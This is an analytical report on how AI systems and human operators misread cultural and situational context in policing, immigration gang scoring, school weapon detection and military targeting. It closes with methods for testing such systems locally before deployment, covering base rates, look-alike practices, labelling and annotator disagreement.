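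This is closer to appearance shift than to meaning shift. The software has no category for "turban" and does not assess what the passenger believes or intends. The officer makes those judgments, and may also decide to check headwear when the scanner has raised no alarm. Searching a turban takes only a few minutes, but it can be humiliating for Sikhs, for whom the turban is an article of faith.

A later GAO report, *TSA Should Assess Potential for Discrimination and Better Inform Passengers of the Complaint Process* (2022), found that religious headwear and some hairstyles could lead to extra screening. But the TSA had not assessed whether its screening complied with its own rules against discrimination. Without such an assessment, nobody can say how much more often Sikh passengers are searched than other passengers, or how often the scanner rather than the officer is the reason.

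A weapon detector that flags a kirpan, a blade that initiated Sikhs carry as a religious duty, has recognised the object correctly. But the detector can't detect whether the person is a threat, and the rules on carrying a kirpan vary from place to place. Raising the detector's threshold until it ignored kirpans would also make it miss other knives of the same size.

The best-known recent American case involved no AI. In 2022 someone called the emergency services about a student with a kirpan at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and campus police handcuffed him. A camera that detects knives could trigger the same police response without a caller, but that remains a foreseeable risk rather than a documented AI failure.

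### Tattoos on a scorecard

In March 2025 the US government sent more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador and accused them of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. It removed many of them under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union then filed a copy of the government's "Alien Enemy Validation Guide" as an exhibit to the *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (2025). An officer adds points on the form for each observation. The table lists some of these observations.

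| Observation | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction for activity related to the gang | 10 |
| Admission of membership to an officer | 10 |
| Tattoos that denote membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia, drawings or dress known to indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Statement from a credible informant, victim or community member | 3 |
| Hand signs used by the gang | 2 |
| Social media posts that display gang symbols | 2 |
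| Group photographs with two or more known members | 2 |

The officer normally validates a person with 8 points or more as a member. At 6 or 7, the officer consults a supervisor and government lawyers. At 5 or fewer, the officer should not validate the person for now.

A tattoo and an item of clothing are therefore enough to reach 8 points without any crime. As a safeguard, the officer must first consult the supervisor and the lawyers if all the points come from symbols and associations. The form still has a line for the supervisor's signature in other cases, but one informant's statement exempts the case from the consultation rule, even though most of the score still depends on what a tattoo and a shirt mean.

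The scoring resembles a simple classifier with a threshold of 8, but someone must first decide whether a tattoo denotes gang membership, and the form doesn't explain how. An officer who mistakes a rose tattoo for a gang sign will award 4 points, and the total will look as exact as one based on good evidence.

In October 2023, a Border Patrol intelligence unit in El Paso circulated a memo, also among the exhibits, that listed tattoos of trains, AK-47 rifles and stars on the shoulders as possible signs of the gang. The unit warned in the same memo that clocks, roses and Chicago Bulls clothing were typical of Venezuelan culture and not a definite sign of membership. Yet in 2025 a clock tattoo on a barber named Franco José Caraballo Tiapa caught an immigration official's attention, his lawyer told Denver7's *Truth Be Told*. The Miami Herald reported that agents had flagged men for roses, crowns,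 watches and basketball symbols.

Hand signs caused similar disputes. A lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that the government had treated her client's tattoo and a gesture in old Facebook posts as proof of membership. She said the tattoo was a tribute to the football club Real Madrid, which the tattoo artist confirmed, and that the gesture is a common sign for rock and roll, or "I love you" in sign language. On the guide's scale, a tattoo is worth 4 points, a hand sign 2 and a social media post with gang symbols 2. The man would reach 8 points if an officer counted the photograph of the gesture as both a hand sign and a social media post. There is no public information on whether anyone scored him that way.

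The government rejected the charge that it had relied on body art. Hyperallergic's *Venezuelan Migrants Allegedly Labeled as Gang Members Based on Tattoos* reports that Robert Cerna, an official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), stated in court that the agency "did not simply rely on" posts, hand gestures or tattoos alone. Aspen Public Radio (2025) quotes the White House press secretary as referring to "a litany of criteria". Both statements are consistent with the guide, which has six categories of evidence, but they don't show what evidence the government had against any particular man. The innocent explanations come mostly from the men's lawyers and families. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish how many identifications were wrong.

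It does show that people had little opportunity to correct a mistake. The notice officers served with the warrant read: "You are not entitled to a hearing, appeal, or judicial review".

The guide doesn't mention software, so these are human judgements made with a checklist. But if someone later trained a model on the completed forms, it would learn the officers' misreadings.

### An alarm that staff had already cancelled

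In Baltimore County, by contrast, people interpreted the scene correctly within two minutes, but armed police still came. On 20 October 2025 a camera system made by Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice, as possibly carrying a gun. The error was not cultural, but the case is useful because the record of what happened next is unusually complete, most of it in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

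| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Trained safety staff review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. They found an empty crisp packet.

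The principal had received the alert as a text message. The system sends these messages to some staff only for their information, and the safety office decides whether to call the police. But the principal opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. According to a second article in The Baltimore Banner, the principal noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds.

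The report that reached the arriving officers described a "suspicious person with a weapon". It left out the original uncertainty and the decision to cancel the alert. A correction prevents harm only if it reaches everyone who might act on the error, and 15 people had received this alert.

Accounts differ on whether the crisp packet triggered the system. Omnilert said the lighting and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun, but the inspector general concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip.

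The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather was not persuaded, and questioned how well the system works on people with dark skin and whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding doesn't fully resolve his concerns, because a system can make more errors for one group without using race as an input. A comparison of false alarms by group would be better evidence, but the published accounts don't include one. According to those accounts, the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

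### Mistaken identity

Errors in facial recognition are much better documented, but they are not cultural misreadings. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police in England and Wales, reported on searches that compare faces in existing images with police photographs. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed other evidence, and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage doesn't show how many matches were correct. An officer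 who checked where the person had been on the day in question might have caught some of the wrong matches.

### Why so few cases are on record

Very few culture-specific AI errors in policing are publicly documented. The 2017 arrest is the clearest case in which software got the meaning of a message wrong and police acted on it. In most of the other cases, a person made the cultural judgement or the software made an error unrelated to culture. The small number of documented cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because police and security agencies publish little that would reveal them.

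Police sometimes conceal the software's role. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training slide about facial recognition that advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." In several stops that began with an AI flag, the real reason came out only because drivers asked questions or went to court. A defendant who doesn't know that a system flagged them can't point out that it misread their route or their clothes.

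Even officers may not know what a system's output is based on. ICE uses ELITE, a tool made by Palantir, to find addresses where it might detain people. An officer testifying about a raid based on one of its leads said he did not know what data the recommendations came from. Without knowing that, he could not have said whether the software had misread something about the neighbourhood.

Regulators can also be unaware of a system's faults. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, learned only in late 2025 of a bias in the facial recognition algorithm that police use with their national database. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the office said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Testers could measure that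 bias by comparing matches with known identities. Cultural errors are harder to count because someone must first establish what the gesture or phrase meant.

Even an agency that keeps records may have no category for these errors. It might record a case as "suspicion unfounded, released" without mentioning the mistranslated greeting. The people affected may also have good reasons to stay quiet. The construction worker deleted his post and declined to speak to The Times of Israel. Without the report in Haaretz, the public would have known from the police statement only that a man was briefly detained over a Facebook page.

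## What is known about cultural misreading in military targeting?

Armed forces publish even less about their mistakes than police do. Nobody has publicly traced a strike to an AI system that misread a custom. Experts have described plausible scenarios, people have made this kind of error in well-documented cases, and in a few accounts Israeli officers describe software that nearly caused such an error.

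### Where AI enters targeting

One use of AI in targeting is detecting objects. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and human intelligence. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate dropped below 30%. These figures are old, and the current system may be much better. They also measure how well the software recognizes objects such as trucks, which is easier than working out why six trucks have stopped outside a house.

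An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Israel's Lavender system scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The officer said the score draws on intercepted phone calls and on family ties, such as having a father who is a known militant.

Armies also use AI to transcribe and translate intercepted speech, and to estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. According to the NZ Herald, the Israeli military used data-mining software to make these estimates in Gaza. An estimate that is too low can make an attack look more acceptable than it is, even if the target is a real fighter.

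All of these are decision-support systems, because a person still decides whether to attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven in the same way, as a system that identifies priority targets and helps choose the weapons. But when software selects which people and buildings an officer looks at, the officer starts from a suspicion that came from the software, so the difference from an autonomous weapon system is smaller than it sounds.

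### Two paths to harm

According to the SIPRI report on military bias, a biased system can harm civilians by mistaking them for threats or by failing to detect them at all. The report's examples are expert scenarios rather than recorded incidents. They come from published research and from a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025, where 15 experts worked through invented cases.

Prepaid phone cards are an example of the first path. Fighters may use them to avoid surveillance, but Bruun and Bo point out that migrant workers may use them just as heavily. Suppose that 60% of fighters use prepaid cards, compared with 10% of settled residents and 90% of migrant workers (the figures are invented). Among settled residents, using a prepaid card multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by six (60/10). Among migrant workers, it should lower the odds by a third (60/90 ≈ 0.67). A system that learned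 only to compare fighters with settled residents will still multiply a migrant worker's odds by six.

A real system would probably combine the card with other clues, but this may not make it much safer, because the clues may all come from the same way of life. Migrant workers are often young men who share rooms, travel in groups and change addresses when a job ends. If the system treats each of these as separate evidence, it counts one innocent fact (that the man is a migrant worker) four times.

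Rifles carried for hunting or celebrations can also be misread as signs of a combatant. This problem matters most where the enemy wears no uniform, because developers then have to describe the enemy by behaviour.

Buildings can be ambiguous too. An arms depot is military by nature, and its shape and construction may help a system recognise it. But a temporary command post may be an ordinary house that is military only because of what people are doing there, so the system has to rely on who comes and goes. A system not trained on local religious practices might mistake worshippers arriving at a building for officers arriving at a headquarters. Several of the experts thought that the more a system has to rely on human behaviour, the more vulnerable it is to bias.

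A system whose training data included no people in wheelchairs may not detect them near a target. SIPRI cites research suggesting that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so prewar data can be badly out of date.

Phone activity is another imperfect sign of how many civilians are present. Suppose software has learned to count two residents for every active phone. If it detects 40 phones near a target, it estimates that 80 people are there. In a poorer district where five people share each phone, the true number is 200. This is a meaning shift, since the same 40 signals now stand for more people, and nothing in the signals reveals the error. A funeral or a religious holiday could cause a similar error by filling a house with relatives when the records list a family of four.

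The system could make both errors at the village wedding. It might classify the men with rifles as fighters and miss the women and children indoors, so an attack would appear justified and likely to harm almost no civilians.

### What people have misread

Human crews have made very similar mistakes. On 21 February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The passengers were civilians, including women and children. When they stopped at dawn to pray, the crew took the prayer as a further sign that they were insurgents, according to a transcript that the Los Angeles Times published in 2011. Helicopters then attacked the convoy. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including two small boys.

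Dawn prayer is an ordinary duty for Muslims. If Afghan civilians pray at dawn as often as insurgents do, seeing a group pray should not change the odds that they are insurgents. The crew treated the prayer as evidence because they already suspected the convoy.

The crew also disputed a report of at least one child from analysts in Florida who were watching the same video. Later descriptions referred to "adolescents". Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry, criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional. Ignorance of Islam explains only part of the error. The crew expected to find fighters, and this affected how they interpreted both the prayer and the children.

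Weddings have led to similar mistakes besides the disputed case at Deh Rawod. On 6 July 2008, an American air strike in Nangarhar province hit a party escorting a bride on foot to the groom's village. US forces at first said they had struck militants, but an Afghan government inquiry found that the strike had killed 47 civilians, most of them women and children. People in that area would recognise a bride's procession, but from the air it can look like any large group crossing the mountains. Less is publicly known about what US forces saw than in the Uruzgan case, so it is harder to say whether they misread the procession or acted on a bad tip.

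In the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, analysts misread context more than culture. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they thought its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Reporters at The New York Times found that the supposed explosives he loaded into the car were probably containers of water for his family. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs.

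People commonly carry water home when their taps have run dry. An analyst who knew this was happening in Ahmadi's neighbourhood might have treated his containers as weaker evidence. But his white Toyota and day of stops around Kabul would still have looked suspicious to anyone who had already decided what he was doing.

If developers used the crews' judgements as training labels, a model would learn the same errors. The Uruzgan video would be labelled as showing insurgents, and the model would learn to associate roadside prayer with the label "hostile". Inquiries corrected the record in these cases, but most strikes never receive one, so most of the wrong labels would remain uncorrected.

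Even with correct labels, a model could learn to treat roadside prayer as a sign of a fighter, because drones spend much of their time following people already under suspicion. Nearly all the roadside prayer in a military archive might therefore show real fighters, since nobody had a reason to film ordinary travellers at dawn.

### Machine translation and bad data in Israeli targeting

The most specific reports of AI-linked errors come from Israel's war in Gaza. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems.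 An intelligence officer told the reporters that faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew had contributed to targeting mistakes.

A longer version of the Associated Press investigation describes the mistranslation of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software used the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. The officer, who was there by chance, caught the mistake. He said people who had been talking about payments could otherwise have ended up on target lists.

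This case resembles the "good morning" arrest, except that there no Arabic speaker seems to have checked the translation in time, while here someone checked it and still missed the error. Both meanings of the word are normal Arabic, so the checker had to understand the conversation to know which was meant, and a transcript already full of talk about weapons would make the wrong meaning seem natural.

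The same officer described a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which any parent in Gaza could have recognized as an exam list. It named at least 1,000 high school students from one part of Gaza. The system had attached it to several people's profiles as evidence that they might be militants, and it was the only incriminating item in their files. He said those people could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed. The published account does not explain why the system treated the list as suspicious, so this may have been a crude data error rather than a misreading of the word "finals".

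In both cases the officer caught the error in time. His general remark about targeting mistakes suggests that other errors were not caught, but he gave no dates, places or victims. He is also a single anonymous source. His account shows that such errors can happen in a working system, but not how common they are.

Other reports support the claim that the software struggled with Arabic. According to two former senior military leaders in the account published by the NZ Herald, an internal Israeli audit found that some AI systems failed to understand key slang words and phrases. A former official added that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system, which made the finding hard to evaluate. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* describes an intelligence chatbot that sometimes missed modern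 slang and occasionally returned pictures of pipes instead of weapons. Officers who specialised in dialects had to refine it.

BSR suspected similar problems in Meta's moderation of Palestinian Arabic in 2021. A moderation system that misunderstands slang may remove someone's post, but in military targeting, the same slang in an intercepted call may become part of a case for killing the speaker.

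Transcription can introduce errors before translation starts. OpenAI has acknowledged that its speech model Whisper sometimes makes up text, including violent rhetoric. The data the Associated Press reviewed did not show which OpenAI models the Israeli military used, so there is no evidence that an invented sentence affected a strike.

Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, which relied on anonymous intelligence officers, reported that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers because their communication patterns resembled those of Hamas operatives. If this is right, the error closely resembles SIPRI's phone card example, because an ordinary job produced behaviour that the system had learned to associate with fighters. Fortune (2024) relayed the same investigation's claim that the military was willing to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.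 People set that policy, and it would have applied even if the system had identified every operative correctly.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In 2024 it denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It told the Associated Press that analysts and senior officers independently examine the targets that AI helps identify, and that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. It also said that the tools produce more targets "not at the expense of accuracy" and have often helped minimise civilian casualties. It gave no error rates in support. The rule about Arabic speakers is sensible, but the "payment" case shows that a reviewer can follow it and still approve a wrong translation.

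Outsiders often cannot tell whether AI contributed to a particular death. In November 2023, an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon hit a car carrying Hoda Hijazi, her mother and her three daughters as they fled. Only Hijazi survived. Before they left, the adults had told the girls to play in front of the house so that drones would see that children were travelling. An Israeli officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, and that the error could have happened at any point before or after that. The military denied that AI was used during the strike, but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target. Nobody has established whether a person or a system saw the girls playing, or whether either identified why they were outside.

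### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts range from 156 to more than 170.

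The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink. But when Central Command, which was running the war, received the Defense Intelligence Agency's data, the data still labelled the building as a military target.

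At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, also describes the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures.

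Accounts of AI's role have changed over the year. Gizmodo reported that officials told The New York Times in March that AI was unlikely to have caused the school strike in Iran and that human error was more probable. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who said the site would have come from a target list that people had compiled over decades.

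Later reports described a larger role for the software. In the autumn, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had taken in the outdated label and recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. These accounts are consistent if people created the wrong label, the software used it to recommend the school, and other people trusted that recommendation.

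Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to reports summarised by 凤凰网. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. It has also said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir may be right that the program worked as designed, but if users thought it was checking the data and Palantir thought that was somebody else's job, neither of them was doing the checking.

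Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts.

None of these accounts describes a cultural misreading. A sports field and brightly painted walls suggest a school to an American almost as readily as to an Iranian. Nobody has reported that a person or a model looked at the recent pictures and misunderstood them. On the evidence so far, the people approving the strike lacked context because the database still held an old fact and they did not see the newer one. More training data about Iranian customs would not have prevented this.

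The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and they could still change this account. Most of what is public comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame the software, its users or another agency.

### Could AI protect civilians better than people do?

Minab is also a strong argument for using more AI. Albergotti argues that software could have found the school by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet. A scan of Iranian business listings did find it. The military already had computer vision that could compare images in detail, but normally used it on a listed target only after a human reviewer had noticed something odd. It isn't clear whether anyone asked for such a check at Minab. A program could run that check on every target, even on a list of hundreds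 that would bore a human reviewer.

Earlier disasters also support the argument. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members under great stress reported that it was descending. After the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general said that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer had to be looking for the child to notice. A detector built only to look for children might have raised the alarm.

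This suggests that AI is more promising for raising doubts than for proposing targets. A false report of a child or a school usually causes a delay while someone checks, or perhaps lets a fighter escape, whereas a false report of a command post may get people killed. Developers could therefore set a low threshold for signs of civilians and accept many false alarms. But staff will start to ignore the alarms if there are too many, and officials were apparently already ignoring warnings before Minab.

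The case for using AI is weaker for customs. Recognising a child depends on seeing the video clearly, and a detector could help with that. At Uruzgan the crew saw the prayer clearly but took it as a sign that the travellers were insurgents. A system trained on archives of suspected insurgents would probably have interpreted it the same way and made the crew more confident. A model trained on broader sources might instead have flagged that Afghan travellers normally pray at dawn. AI in general therefore has no clear advantage over a tired analyst in interpreting customs, because the result depends on what the particular system has learned and whether anyone consults it.

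Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies the way militaries already work can speed up these errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, is more critical. She told Democracy Now! that large language models are too inaccurate and unreliable to decide whether people belong on a target list, and she doubts that human reviewers correct the mistakes in practice.

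A lower error rate wouldn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, either. By O'Connor's account, the campaign in Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. As a hypothetical comparison, suppose that without AI the same forces could have struck 4,000 targets in a month and misidentified 2% of them, and that with AI they struck the actual 13,000 and misidentified 1%. Mistakes would still rise from 80 to 130. A faster campaign may save lives by ending a war sooner, but this war has so far provided little evidence of that, since it was still going on nearly nine months later.

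Researchers could get better evidence by giving the same recorded cases to analysts working alone, analysts working with AI and the AI by itself, then counting how many civilians each group mistook for fighters and how many it failed to see. The cases would have to include correct strikes and harmless scenes that nobody attacked, since a system could score perfectly on the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes by calling everyone a civilian. People who know the area would have to help establish what was happening, or the system would get credit for repeating the original crew's assumptions.

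Recorded video can't show how officers behave when a system gives them hundreds of targets in a day. To find out, investigators would have to examine the sites of a random sample of real strikes, including those nobody complained about, and compare civilian deaths, per strike and in total, with those in similar operations that used less AI. Armies could also log each time a warning from the software led someone to cancel an attack, and later check whether the people spared were civilians. The Israeli military has said that AI often helped to minimise casualties, and it may have many such cases to support this, but it has not published them.

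## How should a system be tested before it is used somewhere new?

Those checks would come after a strike, whereas testing a system before anyone relies on it could catch some of the same errors without hurting anybody. This works only if the test resembles the place where the system will be used. Published tests rarely do, and a respectable score on one can be badly misleading.

In a test by Yerukola and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged 87% of offensive gestures (its recall) but also wrongly flagged 58% of the others, a specificity of 42%. Offensive gestures were common in that dataset. If a platform checked 10,000 pictures of gestures and only 100 were offensive, then at the same rates GPT-4o would correctly flag 87 pictures and wrongly flag 5,742.

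| | Offensive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 5,742 | 5,829 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 4,158 | 4,171 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 1.5% of the flags are right. Someone who picked pictures at random would be right 1% of the time, so the platform learns very little from a flag. Reviewers would have to look at more than half of the pictures to find the 87 offensive ones. Even perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags to only 1.7%. For half of the flags to be right, specificity would have to rise from 42% to about 99.1%.

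*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that hate speech detectors performed much worse on real posts than on existing tests. The researchers drew random samples of 20,000 posts for each of eight languages and four countries from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022. Three people labelled each post, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. The detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was 87.2% on sentences written specially for testing, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random samples.

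Average precision automatically falls when hateful posts are rarer, so the detectors may not have been that much worse at telling posts apart. But a platform has to find hateful posts at the rate they actually occur. The detectors also confused hateful posts with merely offensive ones, which were 2.5 to 19 times as common. The models tested were public and from 2024 or earlier, so newer or private ones may do better.

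### What present tests leave out

An average over many places can hide a failure in one of them. For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), local experts in six Asia-Pacific countries wrote questions to go with pictures, and three vision-language models answered them. On a scale where 0 is safest, the weakest model scored 0.24 in Singapore when the questions were in English and 0.64 when they were in Tamil. An average over all six countries would not show this gap, though its exact size is uncertain because the AI judge that marked the answers was unreliable.

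NormViz-Bench and *Pluralis* also both test how a model judges everyday behaviour, and neither tests whether it can tell a wedding from an attack. NormViz-Bench mostly covers etiquette. *Pluralis* comes closer to real danger, for example with a question about whether to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore, where importing one is illegal.

Many tests also lack labels from people in the place where the system will be used. In *Multi3Hate*, people from different countries agreed on about 74% of the labels for the same memes on average, and Americans and Indians agreed on only 67%. The models agreed most with the American labels, even when the memes and questions were in another country's main language. A developer who checked these models only against American labels would overestimate how well they work in India.

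Organisations that use these systems publish little about how well the systems work. Tonneau and colleagues note that platforms' transparency reports omit detailed performance figures or present them misleadingly. Meta doesn't collect sufficiently detailed data on its enforcement against symbols, and police forces and armies publish less than Meta does.

### Listing the look-alikes

A local test should start with a list of innocent practices that resemble whatever the system is meant to detect. Testers can ask residents who else shares each feature of the target. If the system is meant to detect groups of armed men, residents might name wedding guests, hunters and shepherds.

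The tests should also include aid workers. Michael Loftus points out in Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026) that they often travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and use a lot of communications equipment. They also talk regularly to armed groups to avoid being attacked by mistake. A system that treats each of these as a sign of a military unit could easily flag aid workers.

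Testers should not expect to reuse a test list from another country. Fewer than 1% of the question-and-picture pairs in *Pluralis* appeared in more than one country. Part of this is chance, because the teams worked separately, but even identical questions such as "Should I eat this?" came with different pictures in each country.

Testers can't easily tell when such a list is long enough. Statisticians have a similar problem when they count animal species, and the Good–Turing estimate is a simple answer. It gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If testers observe 500 gatherings and ten kinds turn up only once, that chance is about 10/500, or 2%.

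After each case, a tester can recalculate the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure, but a tester who stops as soon as the result looks good will tend to stop during a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem for AI systems with a method that gives an upper limit on that chance. The limit holds with the chosen confidence no matter when the tester stops.

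In this method, an imaginary gambler bets before each case that no new kind of failure will appear. The odds would be fair if new kinds appeared in, say, 2% of cases. If the true rate is 2% or more, the gambler can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence that the rate is lower. The rate falls as testers discover more kinds of failure, so the method combines the winnings of gamblers who start at different times.

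Li and colleagues tried this on records of AI coding agents, not on cultural errors. To use it in a new country, testers would need someone who can recognise a new kind of misreading. The cases must also come from the conditions the system will work in, or the testers must know how they differ and correct for it. If they collect all their footage outside the wedding season, the 2% doesn't cover weddings.

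### Collecting and labelling cases

Testers need two collections of real cases. One should be a random sample of what the system will see, to show how common harmful cases are and how many false alarms the system raises. But this sample will contain few harmful cases. Tonneau and colleagues found only 31 hateful posts among 20,000 from Kenya, and an earlier random sample of Nigerian posts, in *NaijaHate* (2024), contained 49.

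If a detector caught 25 of the 31 hateful Kenyan posts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 91%. If hateful posts are as rare as they were in the Kenyan data, testers would have to label about 194,000 posts to find 300 hateful ones. So they also need a second collection, built by deliberately searching for real threats and for the practices on the list. Its weakness is that people tend to find the obvious examples. For a camera system, both collections should come from the same kind of camera, at the same height and in the same light as in real use.

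Local people should check every case. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators, is a good model. Two student researchers, at least one a native speaker of the setting's language, judged whether each proposed harm was real and whether two sources supported it. Their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A native speaker from outside the research team then reviewed every remaining prompt and rejected any that were not harmful in that culture. There were few of these outside reviewers, however, and only one covered India.

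The next step is to build pairs of cases that differ only in the detail that changes their meaning, and to score each pair as a whole, as NormViz-Bench does. For example, one picture might show men in a courtyard firing upwards beside a bridal procession, while the other shows the same men firing along the road at a convoy.

Other pairs should keep the same picture but change the place, to test for meaning shift. The test also needs some cases that nobody could settle from the picture alone. The right response to these is abstention, which means passing the case to a person. Without them, a system that always guesses would look as good as one that abstains when it should.

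### Keeping the disagreement

Local people will disagree about some cases, and testers should record the disagreement instead of settling it by vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a dataset of posts that annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Of the disagreements, 42.6% were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Models were 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on others. Training them on the full spread of votes, or on each annotator's labels separately, did not close the gap. A test that drops disputed posts will therefore make a system look more accurate than it is.

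Agreement among raters can also be too high. In *Pluralis*, it was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. The raters in Singapore came only from Malay and Tamil groups, with no Chinese Singaporeans, so they may have agreed partly because the group left out people who would have objected. In Korea, agreement was above 0.9 for English questions and about 0.5 for Korean ones, but different people rated the two sets, so language may not be the reason for the gap.

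Disputes about facts need different treatment from disputes about values. Whether a meme is hateful is a matter of judgement, so it makes sense to publish how many people chose each label. But whether gunfire came from a wedding or an attack is a question of fact, and a majority vote would record the wrong answer if four people from the capital thought it was an attack and one villager recognised the groom's family.

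### Reporting the results

Testers should report false alarms and misses separately for each region, language and practice on the list, rather than a single score for each country. In *HateDay*, the best detector had an average precision of 42.9% on Indian posts, 12.3% on American ones and 9.1% on Kenyan ones. But hate was much more common in the Indian sample (1.7% of posts) than in the Kenyan one (0.2%), and that raises average precision even if the detector is no better at recognizing hate. Recall (the share of hateful posts it catches) and specificity (the share of harmless posts it correctly leaves alone) would show more clearly how well it works in each country.

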